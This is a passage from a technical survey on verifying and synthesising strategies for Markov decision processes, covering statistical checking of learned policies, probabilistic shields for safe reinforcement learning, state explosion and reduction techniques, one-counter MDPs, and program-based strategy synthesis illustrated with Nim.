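*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) makes this comparison for strategies written by language models. It computes the exact value of each strategy on its induced chain and uses the best value over all strategies as the reference. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same kind of check to language models that choose the actions themselves. This works only if the model receives only the current state, since a record of earlier moves would make its choices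 depend on the history. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) checks strategies learned by imitating examples. Two networks with very different weights can induce identical chains, in which case they satisfy exactly the same requirements.

If only a simulator is available, the user can test the finished strategy statistically. Because the strategy is fixed, each run is an independent sample from the same Markov chain. For a requirement with a deadline, each run either meets it or doesn't, and about 26,500 runs are enough to estimate the probability of meeting it to within 0.01 with 99 per cent confidence, regardless of the number of states. This is the basic form of statistical model checking, and it provides a guarantee for the strategy that training returned, not just for the training procedure.

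Confirming very small probabilities this way takes many runs. To show with 99 per cent confidence that a strategy fails less than once in a million runs, a tester needs about 4.6 million runs without a failure. If the task has no deadline, the tester also has to know when a run can no longer succeed, which again requires $p_{\min}$ or knowledge of the possible transitions.

### Blocking unsafe actions

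Checking a strategy after training does not prevent accidents during training. A shield works during training, either allowing each action the learner proposes or replacing it with a safer one. Computing a shield requires a list of unsafe states and a safety model, which is an MDP that includes everything relevant to safety but can omit the rest, such as the positions of the coins in Pac-Man.

In the simplest case, the system must never enter an unsafe state. A model checker finds all states from which some strategy can avoid the unsafe states with certainty, and the shield blocks every action that might lead out of this set. If the failure state of the five-state game is unsafe, the shield blocks only action b in state B. The learner can still discover the strategy "always t", and it can also move between I and B forever.

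Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) recall in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that this kind of shield has the ideal properties of making every strategy safe and never overruling one that was already safe. But many systems can't avoid all risk, so the designer has to set a threshold, for example a probability of at most 0.1 of ever entering an unsafe state.

A common method, called a $\delta$-shield, compares each action with the safest one in the same state. It might, for example, block an action only if it more than doubles the lowest achievable risk. Heck and colleagues use a small example to show that this does not guarantee a limit on the total risk. An agent passes through three stages. In each of the first two, it can take a safe route or a shortcut with a 0.1 chance of disaster, and in the last stage a 0.1 chance is unavoidable. The lowest achievable risk is therefore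 0.1 at every stage. One shortcut raises it to 0.19, which is less than double, so the shield allows the shortcut both times. An agent that takes both has a total risk of 0.271, nearly three times the lowest achievable. With twenty such shortcuts in a row, the total would be 0.89.

### Why no probabilistic shield is perfect

Suppose a coin toss sends an agent to room 1 or room 2. Each room has one harmless action and one that leads to disaster, and the threshold for the probability of disaster is 0.5. An agent that would take the dangerous action in only one of the rooms meets the threshold exactly, whichever room it is. An agent that would take it in both rooms is certain to reach disaster.

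When an agent in room 1 proposes the dangerous action, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in room 2. Allowing the action in both rooms is unsafe, but blocking it in either room overrules an agent that was safe. Heck and colleagues use this argument to prove that, for every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, some MDP has no shield with both ideal properties.

The paper also defines shields with weaker guarantees. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in the branches that chance didn't lead it into. It never overrules a safe strategy, but it can let the total risk exceed the threshold. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those branches, so it always keeps the total risk within the threshold. In the experiments, the pessimistic shield was no more permissive than the strict shield for zero risk, and the optimistic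 shield blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions.

A third design starts by allowing only the safest actions and adds permissions one at a time, based on what the agent has tried to do. Before each addition, a program computes the risk of the riskiest strategy that the shield would then allow. In the example with two rooms, the shield could permit the dangerous action in room 1, but it would then have to refuse that action in room 2 forever. The order of requests matters because a useless permission can use up allowed risk that a valuable one would need.

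The shield must add permissions only between runs. If it added them during a run, an agent could get permission in room 1 on one run and in room 2 on another, which would bring the total risk to 1. In the experiments, these shields were safe and much more permissive than the pessimistic shield, but they can require a large record of past behaviour.

### Giving the learner a risk allowance

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) avoids the problem with the two rooms by adding an allowance to each state, which is the highest probability of disaster still permitted from there. When the learner chooses an action, it also assigns an allowance to every possible next state. Their average must not exceed the current allowance, and each must be at least the smallest risk achievable from its state. Before the coin toss, an agent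 with allowance 0.5 could assign 1 to room 1 and 0 to room 2, or the reverse, so both safe strategies remain possible.

In the five-state game with a threshold of 0.1, the player starts in I with an allowance of 0.1. After action t, the player still has this allowance, whether the next state is T or I again. The goal needs no allowance and B follows T with probability 0.2, so in T the player can assign B an allowance of 0.5 (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1). The gamble b in B fails with probability 0.5, so the player may choose it. A player who goes directly from I to B arrives with an allowance of only 0.1 and may choose b there at most a fifth of the time.

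The threshold affects how quickly the learner can finish the game. With a threshold of 0.1, the fastest permitted strategy plays t in I and b in B, and the game takes 11.2 steps on average. With a threshold of 0, the only permitted strategy that finishes is "always t", which takes 14 steps on average.

To build the shield, a program first computes the lowest achievable risk for each state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the upper bounds from interval iteration, since plain value iteration could underestimate the risk. If the bound for the starting state exceeds the threshold, the program can't build the shield. They prove that otherwise every memoryless strategy in the extended process meets the threshold, including the poor strategies a learner tries early in training. If the computed risks are exact, the best strategy in the extended process is also the best of all safe strategies.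 If they are slightly too high, the loss in reward tends to zero as the bounds improve, provided some strategy is safer than the threshold requires.

They tested the shield with PPO, a widely used deep RL algorithm, on six problems with between 81 and more than 100,000 states and thresholds from 0.001 to 0.05. The largest was a version of Pac-Man with one ghost, and its safety model left out the coins. The shielded learner met the threshold throughout training on every problem. It came close to the full reward on the four grid problems that give a reward of 1 for reaching a destination. Two popular methods that learn the safety constraint along with the task also seemed to satisfy it, but collected less reward.

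The main drawback was slower learning, because the learner has to choose allowances as well as actions. The delay was small on most problems but substantial on two where an agent has to get past a lava field. Unshielded PPO quickly learned to go straight ahead, while the shielded learner had to discover a safer route.

The threshold applies to each run separately. With a threshold of 0.01, a learner that trains for 300 runs can have a 95 per cent chance of at least one accident. To limit the risk for the whole training period, a designer has to divide the acceptable total risk by the number of runs and use the result as the threshold.

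### Shields without a known model

These guarantees depend on the probabilities in the safety model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces those probabilities with ranges learned from samples and requires the threshold to hold for the worst probabilities within the ranges. The resulting shield is, with high confidence, safe in the real process. With few samples, the ranges are wide and the shield has to be strict. In the experiments, the learner recovered a strong reward as the number of samples grew.

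*ProSh* (2025) uses a learned estimate of the risk instead of a model, so its guarantee is only as good as that estimate. Its theory covers only environments in which actions have no random effects. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns how the system moves and, when necessary, switches to a backup strategy computed in advance. It notes that shields based on sampling from a known random model scale poorly and lose any meaningful guarantee when the required level of safety is high.

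When the safety model is known but too large to solve, a program can look only a few steps ahead. Chakraborty (2023), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Advice*, uses a Pac-Man grid with four ghosts and about $10^{16}$ reachable states. Before considering a move, the program checks whether Pac-Man can stay safe for the next eight steps whatever the ghosts do, and discards the move if he can't. This rules out many fatal mistakes, but a move that passes the test can still lead to a position where the ghosts can force a capture on the ninth step.

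## How large a model can be

Solvers, certificates and most shields work from a list of states. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of components or variables, so even a system with a short description can have a list too long for any computer to handle. Researchers call this state explosion.

Suppose a system has ten components, and each can be in ten states. A state of the whole system combines one state from each component, so there are $10^{10}$, or ten billion. Value iteration stores a number for each of them, which takes 80 GB at 8 bytes per number. Interval iteration needs two such lists. If each state has two actions with two possible successors each, and each transition needs 8 bytes for its probability and 8 for the number of the next state, the transitions take another 640 GB. With value iteration, a computer with 16 GB of memory could hold about 220 million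 states of this kind. An eleventh component would multiply the number of states by ten, so the memory would have to double more than three times to make room for it.

Even a small program, such as the one for the orchard game, can have thousands of states. Each of the four trees holds between 0 and 4 pieces of fruit, which makes 625 combinations, 624 of which leave fruit to pick. While the game is running, the raven is one to five steps away, and the die either shows one of six faces or is about to be thrown. This gives 624 × 5 × 7 = 21,840 states. Adding 5 final states in which the players have won and 624 in which they have lost gives a total of 22,469. Volk and colleagues also build a version with two trees, two pieces of fruit on each and a raven two steps away, which has only 90 states. With ten trees and a twelve-sided die, the full game would have about 645 million.

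Volk and colleagues kept the count lower by not recording whose turn it is, since the players cooperate, or what is in the basket, since that follows from what is left on the trees. Recording the turn for four players would make the model roughly four times as large without changing the probability of winning.

### Why polynomial time is not enough

Linear programming solves MDPs in time polynomial in the size of the explicit table, but the description people write is much shorter than that table. If each component has ten states, going from ten components to twenty roughly doubles the length of the description but raises the number of states from $10^{10}$ to $10^{20}$.

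Even an algorithm that read each transition only once would be too slow for large models. With four transitions per state and a billion operations per second, one round of value iteration takes 40 seconds for ten components and nearly 13,000 years for twenty. The new strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming doesn't change this, because it also needs the whole table as input.

### How far current tools get

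The practical limit depends on the task:

| Task | Size and time |
|---|---|
| Reading a compact description in the PRISM language | Tens of millions of states in seconds |
| Reading a PRISM description that lists every transition | 10,000 states in seconds, 100,000 not within an hour |
| Solving to within one millionth, verified solver | Up to 100 million states |
| Solving and certifying, Storm with 4 cores and 16 GB | Usually out of time after 15 minutes above ten million states |
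| Building the induced chain of a neural network | 40,960 states in 22 minutes |

The first two rows come from Andriushchenko and colleagues, who generated a random model and wrote it out state by state. PRISM handles large models well when they have a regular structure, but a random model has no short description, so its file becomes enormous. The other rows repeat results from earlier sections by Kohlen, Chatterjee, Gross and their colleagues.

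*Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* puts the limit for value iteration lower, at a few million states, and says that linear programming often falls behind other methods above a few thousand states. The verified solver's results show that the limit for value iteration is now too low for many models. It can also be too high, since interval iteration needs seven million rounds for the benchmark with 41 states.

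Exact answers are harder to get. In tests by Hartmanns and colleagues, exact policy iteration solved 50 of the 80 problems, while the best sound methods solved 77. These scores don't show how large a model can be, because the researchers left out problems that no algorithm could solve quickly. Their wider collection gives a little more evidence about exact methods. Storm's exact methods produced a reference answer for only 30 of its 47 problems about robots and similar agents on grids.

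All these models have discrete states. *ARCH-COMP25 Stochastic Models* (Abate, 2025) describes a separate competition that compares tools for systems with continuous variables, which have infinitely many states.

### Storing the table as a diagram

A decision diagram can store a number for every state without listing the states. It branches on one variable at a time until it reaches a leaf that holds the number, and branches that continue the same way share their lower parts. Suppose the value of a state in the ten-component system depends only on how many components have failed. After the first three components, only the number of failures so far matters, so the diagram needs four nodes at that level. In total it needs 55 branching nodes and 11 leaves instead of ten billion numbers. Real tools branch on single bits, which makes the diagram a few times larger.

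The diagram contains the same numbers as the list, so any error bound stays valid. But it saves memory only when many states have equal values. If every component has a different probability of being repaired, the diagram may have to distinguish all 1,024 combinations of working and failed components. If the exact state of each component matters, the diagram can need ten billion leaves, and it will then take more memory than a plain list.

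Probabilities often cause this problem, since small differences between states lead to different values. In *1–2–3–Go! Policy Synthesis for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes*, Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) note that diagrams, abstraction and the use of symmetry work well for systems without probabilities but are harder to apply efficiently to MDPs. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, current tools very often list states explicitly when they store and solve a model. Storm still offers both diagrams and explicit lists, as well as a mixed approach that builds the model as a diagram and converts it to a list before solving. Azeem and colleagues ran all of Storm's versions on each problem and kept the fastest time.

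### Merging equivalent states

In the orchard game, a position with one apple and three pears left is as good as one with three apples and one pear, if the other trees are the same. A program can therefore ignore which fruit is which and record only how many trees hold 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 pieces. This reduces the 625 combinations to 70 and the 22,469 states to fewer than 2,000.

The general form of this idea is bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels and every action in one has a counterpart in the other that leads to the same groups of equivalent states with the same probabilities. Merging bisimilar states doesn't change the probability of any LTL formula over those labels. Because the labels must match, computing the probability of collecting all the cherries requires keeping the cherry tree separate, which leaves 175 combinations.

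Merging is less useful in practice than this example suggests. When Hartmanns and colleagues tried it in Storm, finding the equivalent states took more time than merging them saved on almost all of their 80 problems. Merging also happens too late to save memory if the tool has to build the full model first. Some methods avoid this by working on the high-level description, for example when a model consists of several identical components.

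A different reduction, which removes forced steps, did better. In the orchard game, once the die shows an apple, the player must pick one, so the probability of winning is the same before and after the pick. Removing such steps leaves fewer than 7,000 states. In mcsta, a reduction based on this idea significantly shortened the running time on many of the 80 problems, although the tool solved one fewer problem.

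Matsumoto, Watanabe and Waga (2026), in *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking*, argue that bisimulation is often too strict for realistic models because it preserves every formula, when the user usually wants to check just one. They remove steps that don't affect that formula. For example, suppose the requirement is that every order eventually leads to a delivery, and that with probability 0.4 an order comes in and a delivery follows in the next step. The automaton for the requirement ends in the same state whether it reads "order, delivery" or only "delivery". A single transition with probability 0.4 and the label "delivery" can therefore replace the two steps, and the state between them disappears if nothing else leads to it.

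In one six-state example, no two states are bisimilar, but shortcuts remove two states. On standard benchmarks, this shortcut method made the whole check up to 18 times faster than Storm alone. It preserves the probability of the chosen formula exactly. It works only for Markov chains, so it can speed up checking a finished strategy but not searching for the best one.

### Exploring only the states that matter

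The method from the previous section that updates bounds along simulated runs can also save memory, because it doesn't have to create a state until a run reaches it. How much it saves depends on how probability is spread over the model.

Suppose that one of the ten states of each component means "working" and the other nine represent various faults. Whatever the strategy, each component has a 0.001 chance of developing a fault during a mission, independently of the others. The probability that three or more develop faults is about 0.00000012, and only 1 + 90 + 3,645 = 3,736 states have at most two faulty components. A program can therefore explore just those 3,736 of the ten billion states, assign a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1 to the rest, and find the best probability of success to within about 0.00000012.

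The bounds are as certain as before, but the method fails when no small group of states accounts for most of the probability. If each component had a 50% chance of developing a fault, half or more of the components would be faulty in most missions, and the program would have to explore a large share of the states. This agrees with PET's mixed results in the previous section.

### Abstraction with refinement

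Abstraction groups states even if they are not equivalent. The abstract model does not record which state of a group the process is in, so the program computes one bound for the most favourable case and another for the least favourable.

Suppose we put T and B from the five-state game into one group. In the most favourable case, the group always behaves like T, and the player can win with probability 1 by repeating t, which reaches the goal with probability 0.8 and otherwise leads back into the group. In the least favourable case, the group always behaves like B, where the player can either gamble and win with probability 0.5 or return to I, which leads back to the group. The best probability of winning is therefore between 0.5 and 1.

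This interval proves that the player can win with probability at least 0.4, without a separate entry for each of the two states. It doesn't prove a probability of at least 0.9, so the program refines the abstraction by splitting a group that causes much of the uncertainty, and computes new bounds. Here, separating T from B restores the original game and gives the exact answer, 1.

Every round gives a valid interval, so the user can stop as soon as an interval settles whether the requirement holds. Abstraction suits models with many details that barely affect the requirement. If the details do matter, the program keeps splitting groups until it has nearly the whole model again, and the earlier rounds are wasted.

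### Solving components separately

If a program can analyse ten components with ten states each one at a time, it has to analyse only 100 states in total. Suppose it proves that each component survives a mission with probability at least 0.99, whatever the other nine do. The probability that at least one fails is then at most 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, so all ten survive with probability at least 0.90. If the components are also independent, the bound improves slightly to $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.904.

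Requiring a bound to hold whatever the other nine do can make it too weak to be useful. A pump that survives with probability 0.99 under normal pressure may have no useful bound if a neighbouring valve can do anything. The designer then has to state an assumption about the valve, prove the pump's bound under that assumption, and prove separately that the valve meets it. Finding a good assumption can be hard. Strategies can also conflict, as when two robots each have an excellent plan for using the only charger but may not be able to follow both plans.

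Another way to divide a model is to cut it at a few states that connect its parts. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* mentions a method that guesses the values of such states and then checks the guesses. Once these values are fixed, the parts no longer depend on each other. So far the known benefit is a theoretical speed-up for models whose parts are connected by only a few states.

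Storm divides a model in a simple way, solving it in parts, starting with the last. But it builds the whole model before dividing it, so this saves time and doesn't help with models that don't fit into memory.

### Generalising from small instances

Many benchmark models are huge only because a parameter, such as the number of computers in a network, has a high value. Azeem and colleagues therefore solve small versions of a model and use the same decisions in the large one.

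Their example is a row of $k$ blocks between the start and the goal. Each block has two positions. In the first, action a moves forward and action b does nothing. In the second, b leaves the block and a goes back. Leaving any block except the last leads to a dead end half the time. The best probability of reaching the goal is therefore $0.5^{k-1}$, which is 1 for one block and about 1 in 500,000 for twenty. This probability falls sharply as $k$ grows, but the best choice is always a in a block's first position and b in its second.

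The procedure has three steps:

1. Storm solves one or more small versions and returns an optimal strategy for each.
2. A program collects the states that these strategies can reach, together with the chosen actions, and learns a decision tree from them. Each branch of the tree compares a variable with a number. If the examples disagree about a state, the most common action wins.
3. The tree chooses the actions in the large version.

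For the row of blocks, solving the version with $k = 1$ is enough to learn the right tree, which has a single test and works for a row of any length. Storm would instead return a table with an entry for each of the $2k+3$ states.

Actions need stable names for this to work. In a model where philosophers share forks, Storm numbers the actions. With three philosophers, action 3 means that the first philosopher eats, but with four it means that the fourth thinks. Azeem and colleagues solve this by giving each action in the PRISM description its own label.

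They tested the method on 21 combinations of a model and a requirement, and compared it with Storm, which had one hour, two cores and 8 GB for each run. The learned strategies were near-optimal in 13 cases. For the largest versions, which Storm couldn't solve, the best value is unknown, so near-optimality is extrapolated from smaller versions. In the other eight cases, the results were usually still better than those of random choices, but randomly chosen strategies did better than the learned ones in a Pac-Man game with a limit of 25 steps and in a protocol for sharing a communication channel among three stations.

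The guarantee comes from the final check. The tree fixes every choice in the large model, which leaves a Markov chain, and chains are easier to solve than MDPs. The strategy's exact success probability is a proved lower bound on the highest probability any strategy can achieve. But there is no upper bound, so the user can't tell how much better another strategy could be. In four cases even the chain was too large to solve exactly, so Azeem and colleagues estimated the probability from simulations, with 99 per cent confidence in three cases and 95 per cent in the fourth.

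If a designer needs a controller that succeeds with probability at least 0.9 and the tree achieves 0.93, a one-sided bound is enough. It is also enough to show that a protocol has a serious flaw, since that takes only one strategy that breaks it. It can't show that a protocol is safe, because safety is a claim about all strategies.

### Learning without a list of states

Deep RL does not need a list of states. A network for the ten-component system can take ten numbers as input, one per component. With a million 4-byte weights, it would occupy 4 MB, and a system with twenty components needs only ten more inputs. However, the convergence theorem and PAC bounds for finite tables no longer apply.

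A small network can still take a long time to train. If the only reward in the row of twenty blocks is at the goal, even the best strategy earns it about once in 500,000 attempts. Azeem and colleagues cite such rare rewards as one reason RL does poorly on large reachability problems. The tree avoids this problem because it learns from the version with one block, where the best strategy always succeeds.

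Gu, Jensen and colleagues, in *Verifiable Strategy Synthesis for Multiple Autonomous Agents*, applied both exhaustive search and learning to an automated quarry provided by Volvo Construction Equipment. Wheel loaders dig up stones and load them onto trucks, which take them to crushers. The vehicles must finish their tasks without hitting obstacles or each other. The model is a timed game in which the environment chooses how long driving and loading take, within given limits, so the requirement has to hold for all possible durations instead of with some probability.

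The exhaustive method searches the whole game for a strategy that always finishes the mission, but adding vehicles causes state explosion. The learning method runs simulations and improves a Q-learning table after each one, so that later simulations head for the goal more often. A model checker then tests the finished strategy against every possible duration. This combination handled more vehicles than exhaustive search could.

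The final check also protects against a weakness of the simulations, which need a probability distribution for the durations. If the chosen distribution is unrealistic, training may produce a poor strategy, but the model checker doesn't use the distribution, so a strategy that can fail won't pass the check. However, unlike an exhaustive search that finishes without finding a strategy, a failed check of a learned strategy doesn't prove that none exists.

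The check has a size limit too, since it must cover every state that the strategy can reach. Gross and Spieker expect a tool that builds the whole MDP to run out of memory sooner than one that builds only the induced chain. In their three games, however, the chain was smaller than the MDP only when the strategy always took the network's most likely action. A designer can therefore make a learned controller for a large system much easier to verify by deploying a deterministic one.

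## Strategies for infinite state spaces

Every method so far relies on a finite number of states. But a queue with no maximum length has a state for every whole number, and a robot's position on a track is a real number. A solver can't list or update all of these states. Some facts about finite MDPs also no longer hold when the state space is infinite, such as that a best strategy always exists.

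### Values that no strategy attains

Batz and colleagues give an example, without any randomness, in which no strategy attains the value. At step $n$, a player can either stop and receive $n/(n+1)$ or go on to step $n+1$. Stopping at step 9 gives 0.9 and stopping at step 99 gives 0.99, so the value is 1. But a player who stops gets less than 1, and a player who never stops gets nothing.

The Bellman equations don't help here. Continuing has value 1 at every step, so it always looks optimal, and a program that picks the best action in each state returns the strategy that never stops. In a finite MDP, such a program could choose an optimal action that also makes progress, but here the only action that ends the game is never optimal.

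Batz and colleagues summarise what remains true, partly from a 1969 paper by Ornstein. Their results cover MDPs with countably many states, finitely many actions and a non-negative reward for reaching a final state:

- If the best expected reward is finite from every starting state, then for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a memoryless deterministic strategy that earns at least $1-\varepsilon$ times the best from all starting states at once.
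- Under the same condition, if any optimal strategy exists, a memoryless deterministic one does too.
- If the goal is to minimise the expected reward, an optimal memoryless deterministic strategy always exists.

Reachability probabilities meet the condition because they never exceed 1. The example meets it too, and the strategy "stop as soon as $n$ is at least 99" earns at least 0.99 from every step.

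Without this condition, a randomized strategy can do better than every memoryless deterministic one. If stopping at step $n$ instead gives a reward of $2^n$, a player who starts at step 1 and tosses a coin at every step, stopping on heads, stops at step $n$ with probability $2^{-n}$. Each step adds 1 to the expected reward, so the expected reward is infinite. A memoryless deterministic strategy stops at one fixed step, so its expected reward is finite.

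A strategy may also need unlimited memory to meet a requirement on infinite runs. In an example based on *Büchi Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2019), a player at home picks a whole number $n$ and goes on a trip. The player returns with probability $1-2^{-n}$ and is otherwise lost forever. The requirement is to be home infinitely often.

A player using a strategy with finite memory takes at least some fixed risk on every trip, so with probability 1 the player eventually gets lost. A player who picks 8 on the first trip, 9 on the second and so on has a probability below 1/128 of ever getting lost. To follow this strategy, the player only needs to know how many steps have passed.

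In 1979 Hill asked whether a step counter is always enough to get close to the best probability of visiting a set of goal states infinitely often. Kiefer and colleagues showed that it isn't. They built an MDP with value 1 in which every strategy that uses only the current state and the number of steps succeeds with probability 0. Adding one bit of memory to the step counter is always enough. Their MDP runs in stages, and looking for a goal state risks permanent failure. The bit records whether the player has already found a goal state in the current stage and can stop taking risks until the next one.

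### One counter

A one-counter MDP is a finite MDP with a counter that each transition raises by one, lowers by one or leaves unchanged. The run ends when the counter reaches zero. The counter can represent the length of a queue, a supply of fuel or the time left.

For example, an explorer at a base camp can pack food for one more day or set out to look for a hut. On each day of the search, the explorer either finds the hut, with probability 1/2, or uses up one day's food. With food for $n$ days, the probability of finding the hut is $1-0.5^n$. Ten days' food gives 0.999, and each extra day's food raises the probability slightly, but an explorer who packs forever never finds the hut. The value is again 1, and no strategy attains it.

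Termination means that the counter reaches zero, whatever the state. Selective termination means that it reaches zero in one of a set of chosen states. In the explorer example, selective termination means running out of food in the hut, where the explorer stays and eats whatever is left.

*One-Counter Markov Decision Processes* (2009) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the states from which the best termination probability is 1 and constructs a memoryless deterministic strategy that attains it. For selective termination, its algorithm takes exponential time to find the states from which some strategy attains probability 1. *Approximating the Termination Value of One-Counter MDPs and Stochastic Games* (2011) gives an exponential-time algorithm that approximates the best termination probability to within any chosen $\varepsilon$.

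| Question about a one-counter MDP | What is known |
|---|---|
| Can a strategy terminate with probability 1? | Polynomial time |
| Can a strategy terminate in a chosen state with probability 1? | Exponential time |
| What is the best probability of termination, to within $\varepsilon$? | Exponential time |
| Is the best probability of termination at least $p$? | Decidability open in 2011 |
| Can a strategy terminate in a chosen state with a probability above a given threshold? | Not known to be decidable in 2025 |

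The last row comes from *Taming Infinity one Chunk at a Time* (Ajdarów, Main and colleagues, 2025), which explains that the question is at least as hard as the Positivity Problem, a well-known problem in number theory. The problem is to decide whether all terms of a linear recurrence sequence are positive. Each term of such a sequence is a fixed weighted sum of the previous few, as in the Fibonacci sequence.

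The connection is easiest to see when the player's only choice is the starting counter value $n$, and each step then lowers the counter by one. Let $q_n$ be the probability that the process is in a given state when the counter reaches zero. The numbers $q_n - p$ form a linear recurrence sequence, and the player can achieve a probability above $p$ exactly when one of them is positive. A program can test each $n$ in turn, but finding no positive term in the first million doesn't rule out a later one.

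An algorithm for the Positivity Problem would also solve the Skolem Problem, which asks whether any term is zero. *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (2026) reports that algorithms exist for the Skolem Problem when each term depends on at most the previous four, and that the problem is open when each term depends on five or more. *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* (Hagihara, November 2026) also describes the Skolem Problem as still open after almost 90 years of work.

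### Strategies that use intervals of the counter

Ajdarów and colleagues avoid this obstacle by limiting the search to strategies with a short description. An interval strategy divides the counter values into intervals and treats all values in an interval alike. For example, the explorer could pack while the counter is below 10 and set out otherwise. In another version, the pattern of intervals repeats; for example, the strategy could depend on whether the counter is odd or even.

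Such descriptions can be exponentially shorter than the usual representation of a strategy as a finite machine. Writing down a threshold of one million takes 20 bits, but a machine that counts up to it needs about a million states.

Three tasks are decidable in PSPACE for both reachability and selective termination: checking a given interval strategy, finding one for given intervals, and finding one when only the number of intervals and their maximum length are given. A program for any of these tasks needs only a polynomial amount of memory, though it may take exponential time.

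The algorithms compress the infinite Markov chain that a strategy induces. They replace all the small movements of the counter within an interval by single jumps between a few selected values. The jump probabilities can be awkward numbers. Suppose that in each step the counter rises with probability 0.5, falls with probability 0.25, and the process breaks down with probability 0.25. Let $x$ be the probability that the counter ever falls one below its current level. After a rise it has to fall by two levels, so

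$$x = 0.25 + 0.5\,x^2.$$

The smaller solution, $1-\sqrt{0.5}$ or about 0.29, is the right one. It is irrational, so a program can't store it as a fraction. The algorithms keep the equations and use procedures that decide whether statements about real numbers are true. Each of the three tasks is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a given number, a problem for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm.

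Interval strategies are not always optimal, but they can come as close as desired to the best probability. A program that keeps allowing more and longer intervals will therefore find a good enough strategy if the best probability is above the threshold, but will search forever if it isn't.

### Computing backwards through a program

A short program can describe an infinite MDP, because its variables can take infinitely many values. Batz and colleagues derive strategies from the text of such a program without building any states. They call the method programmatic strategy synthesis. The user chooses a quantity, such as the final value of a variable, and the calculation works out its expected value from the last line to the first:

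- For an assignment such as `x := y + 2`, it replaces x by y + 2.
- For a coin toss, it takes the average of the two branches, weighted by their probabilities.
- For a choice, it takes the larger of the two branches' results if the goal is to maximise, and the smaller if the goal is to minimise.

Consider this program, in which the aim is to make the final value of x small on average:

```
choose:                 x := y   or   x := z
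with probability 1/2:   x := 0   otherwise   x := 2x
```

The quantity at the end is x. Before the coin toss, its expected value is ½ × 0 + ½ × 2x, which is also x. Before the choice, the expected value is y if the player takes the first branch and z if the player takes the second, so its minimum is the smaller of y and z.

The comparison also gives the strategy. The method adds a condition, called a guard, to each branch, so that the program can take the first only if y ≤ z and the second only if y ≥ z. If y and z are equal, the program can take either branch, since both are optimal. The guarded program is a complete strategy for infinitely many starting values.

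For programs without loops, this procedure always finds an optimal strategy. Batz and colleagues apply it to the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three curtains, the host opens another that hides nothing, and the contestant may then switch to the remaining one. The resulting program always switches and wins with probability 2/3, the highest possible.

### Loops need an invariant

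A loop can repeat any number of times, so the backward calculation might never reach the start of the loop. The user therefore supplies an invariant, a formula that bounds the expected outcome at the start of every iteration. To prove an upper bound, the invariant must be at least the final quantity when the loop has ended and, while the loop is running, at least its own expected value after one more iteration.

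In one of the paper's examples, each iteration tosses a coin. On heads the loop ends. On tails the player either squares x or adds 1 to it, and the loop continues. Suppose we want the expected final value to be at most one more than the initial value. We propose the invariant x + 1 while the loop is running and x once it has ended. After one more iteration, its expected value is

$$\tfrac12 x + \tfrac12 \min(x^2+1,\; x+2),$$

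which is never more than x + 1, so the invariant passes.

The strategy comes from comparing the two terms inside the minimum. Squaring is better when x² ≤ x + 1, which for non-negative x means x ≤ (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618. The resulting program squares x if it is at most this limit and adds 1 otherwise.

The strategy is only guaranteed to meet the bound that the invariant proves, which can be loose. If x starts at 0.5, the program keeps squaring it, and the expected final value is about 0.32, far below the proved bound of 1.5. A suitable invariant exists for every upper bound that some strategy can meet, but no general algorithm can compute it.

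For a lower bound, the user must also prove that the loop ends. In the game that pays $n/(n+1)$, the invariant "1 while the game is running" passes the tests for a lower bound because going on keeps it at 1, but it would lead to the strategy that never stops. If the invariant and the final quantity are bounded, it is enough to prove that the loop ends with probability 1 whatever the player chooses. For unbounded quantities, Batz and colleagues require a finite expected running time and a further technical condition.

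### A strategy for every game of Nim

In one version of Nim, $N$ tokens lie on a table and two players take turns to remove 1, 2 or 3. Whoever takes the last token loses. Player 1 chooses at random, and we want a strategy for player 2. A model checker could solve the game separately for $N = 20$ and $N = 21$, but the program that models the game treats $N$ as a variable, so one proof covers every number of tokens.

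What matters is the remainder when we divide the number of tokens left by 4. The invariant gives a lower bound on player 2's probability of winning:

| Whose turn | Remainder 1 | Any other remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 (random) | 1 | 2/3 |
| Player 2 (controlled) | 0 | 1 |

When the game is over, the invariant is 1 if player 2 has won and 0 otherwise.

We check the table one entry at a time. If player 2 moves and the remainder isn't 1, some move leaves player 1 with remainder 1, which is worth 1. If player 1 moves with remainder 1, none of the three moves leaves player 2 with remainder 1, so player 2 still wins with certainty. If player 1 moves with another remainder, exactly one of the three equally likely moves leaves player 2 with remainder 1, and the other two are worth 1, so the average is 2/3. We don't need to check the entry 0, since a probability can't be negative. Every move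 removes at least one token, so the loop always ends.

The original program lets player 2 make any move at any time. Comparing the invariant after each move gives stronger guards:

| Remainder | Moves that the guards allow |
|---|---|
| 0 | Take 3 |
| 1 | Take 1, 2 or 3 |
| 2 | Take 1 |
| 3 | Take 2 |

If player 1 moves first, any strategy that respects these guards wins with probability at least 2/3 for every $N$. If player 2 had to start with a single token, no strategy could win.

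The bound is exact for two, three and four tokens but loose for larger games. With 20 tokens, player 2 loses only if player 1, who moves at random, picks the one good move five times in a row, so player 2 wins with probability 242/243. The bound is lower because the invariant counts remainder 1 on player 2's turn as a loss, although player 1 will probably make a mistake later. The strategy is already optimal, so a sharper invariant would raise the bound without changing the moves.

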